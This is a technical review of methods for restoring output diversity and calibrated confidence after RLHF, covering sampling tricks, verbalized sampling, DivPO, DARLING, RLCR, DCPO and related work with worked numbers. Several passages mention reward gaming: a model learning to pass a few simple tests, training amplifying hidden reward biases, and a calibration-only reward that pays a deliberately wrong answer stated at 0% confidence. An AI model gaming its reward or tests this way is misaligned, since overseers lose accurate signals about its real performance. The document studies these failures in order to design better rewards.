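How much human preferences count as evidence for RLHF depends on how well raters can check the answers. Stiennon and colleagues' labelers rated accuracy separately and could check a short summary against a short post, so the improvement they reported is fairly secure. When someone with a few minutes and no sources prefers one long answer to another, that preference is much weaker evidence of which answer is correct.

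Users and developers therefore need checks that don't depend on how well an answer reads, such as comparing a quotation with its source or asking a question again without hinting at the expected answer. These checks must also be harder to satisfy than those used in training. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study ran the programs, but their three to five simple tests were often too few to expose a model that had learned to pass such tests.

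## Methods that restore variety or calibration while keeping quality

Checking answers limits the harm from convincing errors, but it doesn't make a model's responses more varied or its confidence more accurate. Some methods try to improve variety or calibration without further training, by changing how a program samples from the model or how a user words the request. Others change the training objective or data.

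### Raising the temperature

Raising the temperature is the simplest way to get more variety, but it raises the probability of bad tokens much faster than it evens out the good ones. Suppose a story can continue in two ways, and the model gives the first word of one a probability of 80% and the first word of the other 20%. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 changes these to 72% and 28%. At the next point, only one word fits. The model gives it 99% and spreads the last 1% evenly over 1,000 unsuitable tokens. The same change in temperature raises the total for the unsuitable tokens from 1% to 32%, because it multiplies very small probabilities by the largest factor.

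Slocum and colleagues give an example of this in the slides for their paper. They asked a DPO model for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a relative. At the ordinary temperature, its stories kept opening with "Dr. Amelia". At a temperature of 1.4, the story began sensibly but broke down into stray code and a Chinese character in the second sentence.

Samplers can remove most unsuitable tokens before drawing one. Min-p sampling keeps only tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. With a fraction of 0.1, it would remove all 1,000 bad tokens in the example. But a sampler that uses only probabilities treats two likely tokens the same way whether both are acceptable or the model is uncertain which one is right.

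Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *Control the Temperature*, address this by raising the temperature only where it is safe. In one of their examples, a model works out the cost of sports gear and reaches the words "So the cleats cost". The most probable next token, 20, leads to the right total of 115, while 30 leads to 105. They define the risk of sampling after the text $x$ as

$$\text{risk}(x) = R(x) - \mathbb{E}_{v}\big[R(x, v)\big]$$

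Here $R(x)$ is 1 if the model reaches the right answer by always taking the most probable token from that point, and 0 otherwise. $R(x, v)$ is defined the same way, but starting after a sampled token $v$. If the greedy continuation is right but 40% of sampled tokens lead to a wrong answer, the risk is 0.4.

The researchers calculated this risk for a set of training problems and trained a small linear classifier to predict it from the model's hidden states. Selective sampling takes the most probable token where the classifier predicts a high risk and samples at a high temperature elsewhere. They tested it on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by plotting accuracy against the variety of phrases in correct answers at a range of temperatures. The area under the curve was 0.42 on GSM8K, compared with 0.38 for min-p alone, and 0.30 on harder prealgebra problems, compared with 0.25. At temperatures of 0.5 or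 below, the two methods had similar results.

Each model needs its own classifier, and training that classifier requires problems with checkable answers. Troshin and colleagues tested the method only on such problems. It isn't clear how to label risky positions in a story, where no single word makes the result wrong.

### The bias for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose a method that needs only a different prompt. They start from a possible cause of the narrowing. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters do too, the reward model learns to give typical text a higher score even when it is no better. Zhang and colleagues write the reward as

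$$r(x, y) = r_{\text{true}}(x, y) + c \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

The reference probability stands for how typical a response is, and $c$ is the strength of the bias. The noise term $\epsilon(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels out. The optimum then has the same form as in the earlier explanation of overconfidence after RLHF, with an added factor for true quality:

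$$\pi^* \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1 + c/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}/\beta}$$

When raters favour typical text, the exponent $1 + c/\beta$ is greater than 1, so training sharpens the reference distribution even among equally good responses. Suppose one of two equally good jokes is three times as common as the other. If $c = \beta$, the exponent is 2 and the ratio becomes 9 to 1, whereas without the raters' bias it would stay at 3 to 1.

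The researchers tested for the bias on 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a public collection of human ratings. Both responses in each pair had the same correctness rating. The more typical response tended to be rated more helpful, with $c$ estimated at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which base model was used to measure typicality.

These estimates are better evidence that a bias exists than of how large it is. *Verbalized Sampling* bases them on the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For a response of $n$ tokens, a reward that depends on the average with coefficient $c$ gives an exponent of $1 + c/(n\beta)$. With $c = 0.57$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that is 1.06 for 100 tokens, whereas putting 0.57 directly into the original formula gives 6.7. Matching pairs on correctness also leaves other differences in quality. A clearly written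 response is usually more probable than a clumsy one, so some of the apparent bias may be a reasonable preference for clarity.

### Asking for several responses with probabilities

Verbalized sampling asks a model for several responses along with their probabilities, for example "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities". A model that has narrowed to its most typical answer will keep telling the same joke when asked for a joke, but the most typical answer to a request for five jokes is a list of five different ones. Zhang and colleagues argue that the most typical answer to a request for responses with probabilities approximates the range of responses the model learned in pretraining.

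The experiment compared prompts on 100 poems, 100 stories and 100 joke topics, with 30 responses to each. The table gives the average variety of meaning across models, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| | One at a time | Plain list of five | Five with probabilities | Reasoning first, then five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 | 25.8 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 | 38.2 |
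| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 | 62.9 |

Asking for a plain list achieves about 60% of the standard method's improvement for stories, two thirds for poems and nearly 90% for jokes. Human ratings show a different pattern, in which asking for probabilities seems to matter for stories but hardly at all for jokes. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), raters gave pairs of stories 2.74 when the model wrote one at a time, 2.76 for a plain list and 3.06 for a list with probabilities. For jokes, the ratings were 1.83, 2.93 and 3.01.

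The standard version lowered quality somewhat, more in smaller models than in larger ones. The versions in which the model reasoned first or was asked for more responses over several turns raised quality in larger models. A Claude model judged the quality, so these results don't show whether human readers would agree.

More varied outputs were also more useful as training data. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on 1,000 math problems that GPT-4.1 wrote one at a time lowered its average accuracy on three benchmarks from 40.7% to 34.5%. Fine-tuning it instead on problems from a plain list raised its accuracy to 42.1%, and using problems from verbalized sampling raised it to 45.5%.

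In one comparison, verbalized sampling recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety. The model's parameters evidently still hold many responses that ordinary prompts don't elicit, even though Karouzos and colleagues concluded that the loss of variety is in the parameters.

Verbalized sampling may have little or no advantage over a well-written request for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the two on simple questions with many answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, asking for all of them reached 92.8% coverage, compared with 77.6% for the original verbalized sampling prompt. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. Adding a request for probabilities to the paper's list prompt slightly helped the Llama model and hurt GPT-4o.

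### Choosing different preference pairs

Prompting for a list doesn't help a developer whose users ask for one story at a time. Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) changes the model itself, by changing which responses DPO learns from. For each training prompt, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, do the following:

1. Sample a pool of responses from the model, 100 in one of their experiments.
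2. Score each response with a reward model.
3. Put responses with scores near the top of the range in a "good" group and those near the bottom in a "bad" group. A setting $\rho$ controls how wide the groups are.
4. Take the most unusual response in the good group as the preferred one, and the most common response in the bad group as the rejected one.
5. Train on these pairs with the ordinary DPO loss.

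Suppose the scores run from 0 to 10 and $\rho$ is 30%, so the good group starts at 7 and the bad group ends at 3. The model often writes responses A (score 10) and C (score 2), and rarely writes B (score 8) and D (score 0). Ordinary DPO on the best and worst responses would train the model to prefer A to D. DivPO trains it to prefer B to C, which raises the probability of a good response it rarely writes relative to a bad one it writes too often.

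In the first test, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had to invent a person and give their first name, birthplace and occupation in a fixed format. More than 10% of the people it invented were named Astrid. Raising the temperature sharply reduced quality. The next table gives the number of different values as a share of correctly formatted outputs, from 10,000 samples per model.

| | First names | Cities | Occupations | Correct format |
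|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30% | 14% | 28% | 46% |
| Online DPO | 12% | 3% | 11% | 99.99% |
| Online DivPO | 52% | 45% | 65% | 99.8% |

"Online" means the model kept generating new training pairs as it learned. DivPO gained almost as much reliability as DPO while producing several times as many different people. This is an easy case, though, because any name in the right format is equally good.

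The trade-off was less favourable for stories. Lanchantin and colleagues trained models to list five keywords for a story title, then had the original Llama model write a paragraph from each list. With keywords from DPO, sixteen stories for one title contained an average of 708 different words, and a reward model scored the stories 0.164. The original model's keywords gave 766 words and a score of 0.161. Keywords from DivPO gave 814 words and 0.160 at $\rho = 30\%$, and 921 words and 0.153 at $\rho = 50\%$. Because the original model wrote all the stories, this test shows that more varied keywords lead to more varied stories, but it doesn't show whether DivPO improves a model's own storytelling.

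### Separating entropy from closeness to the reference model

Soft Preference Learning, the method that Slocum and colleagues propose, gives separate weights to the two parts of the KL penalty, entropy and closeness to the reference model:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $H(\pi)$ is the entropy and $H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the cross-entropy, which is high when the model writes text that the reference model finds improbable. If $\alpha = \beta$, this is the ordinary RLHF objective. The optimum is

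$$\pi^* \propto \big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}\big)^{\beta/\alpha}$$

This is the ordinary optimum with a temperature of $\alpha/\beta$ applied to complete responses. In the earlier example with four responses and $\beta = 0.1$, the common good response had a probability of 89.0% and the rarer good one 10.9%. With $\alpha = 0.2$, these become 72.6% and 25.4%. The two bad responses rise from 0.04% to 1.9% in total, so the added variety lowers quality, but much less than in the example with 1,000 unsuitable tokens.

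The formula alone doesn't guarantee coherent text. If a billion nonsensical strings each have a probability of $10^{-12}$, they make up 0.1% of the total. Taking square roots raises each to $10^{-6}$, and together they outweigh all the sensible responses. The trained models still stay coherent, presumably because training stops well short of this optimum.

With $\alpha/\beta = 2$, Slocum and colleagues' model wrote a readable story about the doctor, now named Dr. Alanna. Across their tests, Soft Preference Learning gave more variety at a given quality than DPO with a higher temperature, even when DPO also used top-k, nucleus or min-p sampling to remove unlikely tokens. On difficult mathematics problems, 30% to 40% of DPO's samples were duplicates. Soft Preference Learning produced more varied solutions, which improved best-of-N sampling results.

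### Rewarding quality and difference together

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DARLING, a training method that reduces the reward for a good answer when other responses repeat it. The method uses a classifier to detect whether two responses to the same prompt mean the same thing, then multiplies each response's quality score by the share of the other responses that differ from it in meaning.

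Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming, and two of them make the same pun on "bug". Each of those two differs from only two of the other three jokes, so its quality score is multiplied by 2/3. If the pun has a quality of 0.9, it gets a reward of 0.6, while a joke with a quality of 0.7 that differs from all three others keeps its 0.7. Because the scores are multiplied, a response with zero quality gets zero reward, however unusual it is.

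The researchers trained two Llama models on 10,000 real user requests. The models generated eight responses to each request, and a learned reward model scored them. The researchers compared DARLING with ordinary GRPO and, for the smaller model, also with DivPO.

| | Win rate, corrected for length | Creative writing rating | Distinct answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters: starting model | 31.9% | 636 | 5.28 |
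| GRPO | 48.7% | 659 | 2.08 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 639 | 4.34 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 905 | 5.49 |
| 70 billion parameters: starting model | 44.6% | 737 | 2.95 |
| GRPO | 73.3% | 1261 | 2.31 |
| DARLING | 80.4% | 1531 | 4.26 |

The GRPO rows show the loss of variety on general requests rather than summaries. Reinforcement learning against a learned reward model cut the smaller model's distinct answers by 61%. DARLING prevented this loss and improved quality further, perhaps because a model that keeps trying different responses finds more good ones. It also beat GRPO on competition mathematics, both in single-attempt accuracy and in the chance of at least one success in many attempts.

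One reason for caution about DARLING's results is that it optimized something very close to the test. The researchers trained its classifier on the same human judgements as the classifier that counts distinct answers in the benchmark. Another is that some of the variety came with worse instruction-following. When asked for one shop that sells leather wallets, with no explanation, the original 70-billion-parameter model said "Amazon" four times. After DARLING, it named three different shops in four answers, but gave a long justification each time.

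MARA raises the rewards of rare good responses, and stance-distribution matching sets targets for how often a model takes each side. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, train for both quality and variety of meaning using determinantal point processes, which favour sets of dissimilar items. Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026), in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, have the post-trained model rewrite the base model's responses, filter the results for safety and instruction-following, and build DPO pairs from them. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* describes pretraining a model on documents paired with descriptions of their meaning, then preserving its distribution over those descriptions during post-training.

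### Sameness that the measures miss

A method that trains for variety can increase only the kinds of variety it measures. DivPO measured word frequencies and response probabilities, and DARLING used a classifier to compare the meaning of responses. Two stories can differ on all these measures even if both open with a description of the weather and move from grief to acceptance.

A 2026 workshop paper, *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, tested for this kind of sameness. It classified stories by emotional arc and type of opening, and found that the range of both narrowed even when models were trained with methods designed to preserve diversity. A preliminary explanation is that training exploits and amplifies preferences hidden in the reward. For example, if a reward model slightly favours hopeful endings, a bonus for unusual wording would not stop the language model from always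 writing one.

The result is preliminary, but it fits how these methods work. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier research for counting repeated words and embedding distances without specifying which features of a story are worth preserving. A developer could add emotional arcs to the diversity measure, but training might then narrow some other, unmeasured feature.

### Why honest confidence can earn the most reward

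To train a model to state its confidence accurately, a developer needs a reward that is highest when the model is honest. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right, and the model states a confidence $q$. The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is

$$0.7(1-q)^2 + 0.3q^2$$

This is 0.30 if the model states 100%, 0.25 if it states 50%, and 0.21, the minimum, if it states the true probability of 70%. Scores whose expected value is best at the true probability are called proper scoring rules. The absolute error, $|q - 1|$ or $|q - 0|$, isn't one. Its expected value is $0.7 - 0.4q$, which is lowest when the model states 100%.

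A calibration reward alone would cause a different problem. A model could give an answer that is certainly wrong, state 0% confidence and receive no penalty at all. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore combine the Brier score with the usual reward for correctness. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the reward is

$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

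where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right and the model honestly states $q = p$, the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

An answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average, one with a 50% chance earns 0.25, and a deliberately wrong one earns 0. The model therefore does best by giving its most likely answer and stating its true confidence.

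Some proper scoring rules fail here. With the logarithmic score, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right earns $0.5 + \log 0.5$, or about −0.19, on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero stated confidence earns 0. Damani and colleagues prove that a bounded rule, suitably weighted, avoids this problem.

They trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have reason to doubt its answer. The next table also gives average results on six other question sets that the models had not trained on.

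| | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other questions: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR with a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point and nearly eliminated the calibration error there. On the other questions, its error was less than half of RLVR's but still large, at 0.21. Ordinary RLVR lowered ECE on HotpotQA because accuracy rose towards the model's already high confidence, but that confidence no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

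Most of the improvement came from the reward, not from the instruction to think about uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues gave the RLVR model the same instruction, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. RLCR also made the model more statistically coherent. When it gave several incompatible answers to a HotpotQA question, its confidence in them added up to about 100%, but on unfamiliar questions the total still exceeded 100%.

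### Separate objectives for accuracy and confidence

RLCR's small loss of accuracy may be larger on harder problems. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that accuracy and calibration conflict when a model is overconfident and tends to be more confident when it is right. An update that favours right answers then also raises the model's confidence, and one that lowers its confidence makes right answers less likely.

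DCPO assigns separate rewards to different parts of the response. The reasoning and answer tokens receive only the accuracy reward, and the tokens that state the confidence receive only the calibration reward. The target for the stated confidence combines whether that answer is correct with the success rate across all eight attempts at the problem.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and averaged the results over five sets of mathematics problems. DCPO reached an accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128, while RLCR reached 56.5% and 0.139. Ordinary GRPO's accuracy was 60.4%, or 57.4% when the prompt also asked the model to state its confidence. RLCR therefore trailed GRPO by 3.9 points or only 0.9, depending on the prompt. DCPO's advantage over RLCR is clearer on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, where DCPO scored 31.4%, RLCR 26.7% and GRPO 32.0%.

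DCPO's calibration reward uses absolute error, which is a theoretical weakness. Suppose a model solves a problem 70% of the time and can't tell which attempts are right. A target that weights the success rate and the individual result equally is 0.85 for right answers and 0.35 for wrong ones. The average absolute error is smallest when the model always states 85% confidence, whereas squared error with the same targets would lead it to state 70%. DCPO's low measured error suggests that this matters less in practice, perhaps because the model can partly recognize its failed attempts.

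Another obstacle is that a model can learn only from the confidence levels it states. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that three models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses, even though many of their answers were wrong. RLCR then reduced Qwen3-8B's average error by shifting its stated confidence among a few high values, but the model got no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If a model states 30% confidence in only one of every 100 responses, about 92% of groups of eight responses contain no such response for the reward to reinforce.

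CalibSFT adds a stage of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem 50 times. If it succeeds in 60% of attempts, for example, right answers get a target confidence of 80% and wrong ones 30%, so the average across all attempts is still 60%. The training data contain equal numbers of responses at each level of confidence, and the model learns to imitate the reasoning only in the right answers. CalibSFT improved calibration and the separation of right from wrong answers with five reinforcement learning methods, including RLCR and DCPO, while accuracy stayed similar.

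*Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses the probabilities of a response's tokens instead of the model's stated confidence. Its method, CAPO, compares right and wrong responses to the same problem and makes the largest corrections where the wrong one is more probable. CAPO improved the ranking of right responses above wrong ones by up to 15% over GRPO, with similar or better accuracy. A program can use a good ranking to choose among several attempts, but a user can't tell from it how likely an answer is to be right.

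All these calibration methods require labels showing whether each answer is correct, and they have been tested only on questions with checkable answers. CAPO's tests covered only mathematics, and DCPO's only mathematics and code, while those of RLCR and CalibSFT also included factual or general reasoning questions. The newer *RL-ARC* (2026) also subtracts a Brier penalty from a reward for correctness. Preference data don't include correctness labels, because a person who prefers one essay to another hasn't said whether either is true. These methods can therefore correct calibration more directly in RLVR than in RLHF.

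### Improving both properties at once

Soft Preference Learning has the best evidence for improving both variety and calibration. Models trained with it gave more varied responses and assigned better calibrated probabilities to multiple-choice options, with no loss of accuracy. This makes sense if the same sharpening causes both problems. Kadavath and colleagues had already corrected much of the miscalibration in Anthropic's early RLHF models by raising the temperature, and Soft Preference Learning builds a similar correction into training. But better calibrated option probabilities don't guarantee that the model will describe its confidence accurately in words.

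RLCR makes a model's stated confidence more accurate but doesn't reward it for varying its answers. Suppose one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 30% chance. If the model always gives the first and states 60% confidence, its average reward is 0.36. If it alternates between the two and states the correct probability for each, its average reward is only 0.225. The model therefore does best by always giving the likelier answer with accurate confidence. That suits factual questions but doesn't help a user who wants ten ideas for a story.

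Verbalized sampling produces several responses and a probability for each. The probability describes how often a response would occur, not how likely it is to be true, so the method does not solve both the variety and calibration problems. A common misconception, for example, could deserve a high probability even though it is unlikely to be true.

A developer could combine a diversity reward for open-ended requests with a calibration reward for factual ones. The rewards would apply to different prompts, so they need not conflict directly, but they would change the same parameters. The studies of DARLING and RLCR each tested only one of these rewards, so they don't show whether a model would keep both gains.
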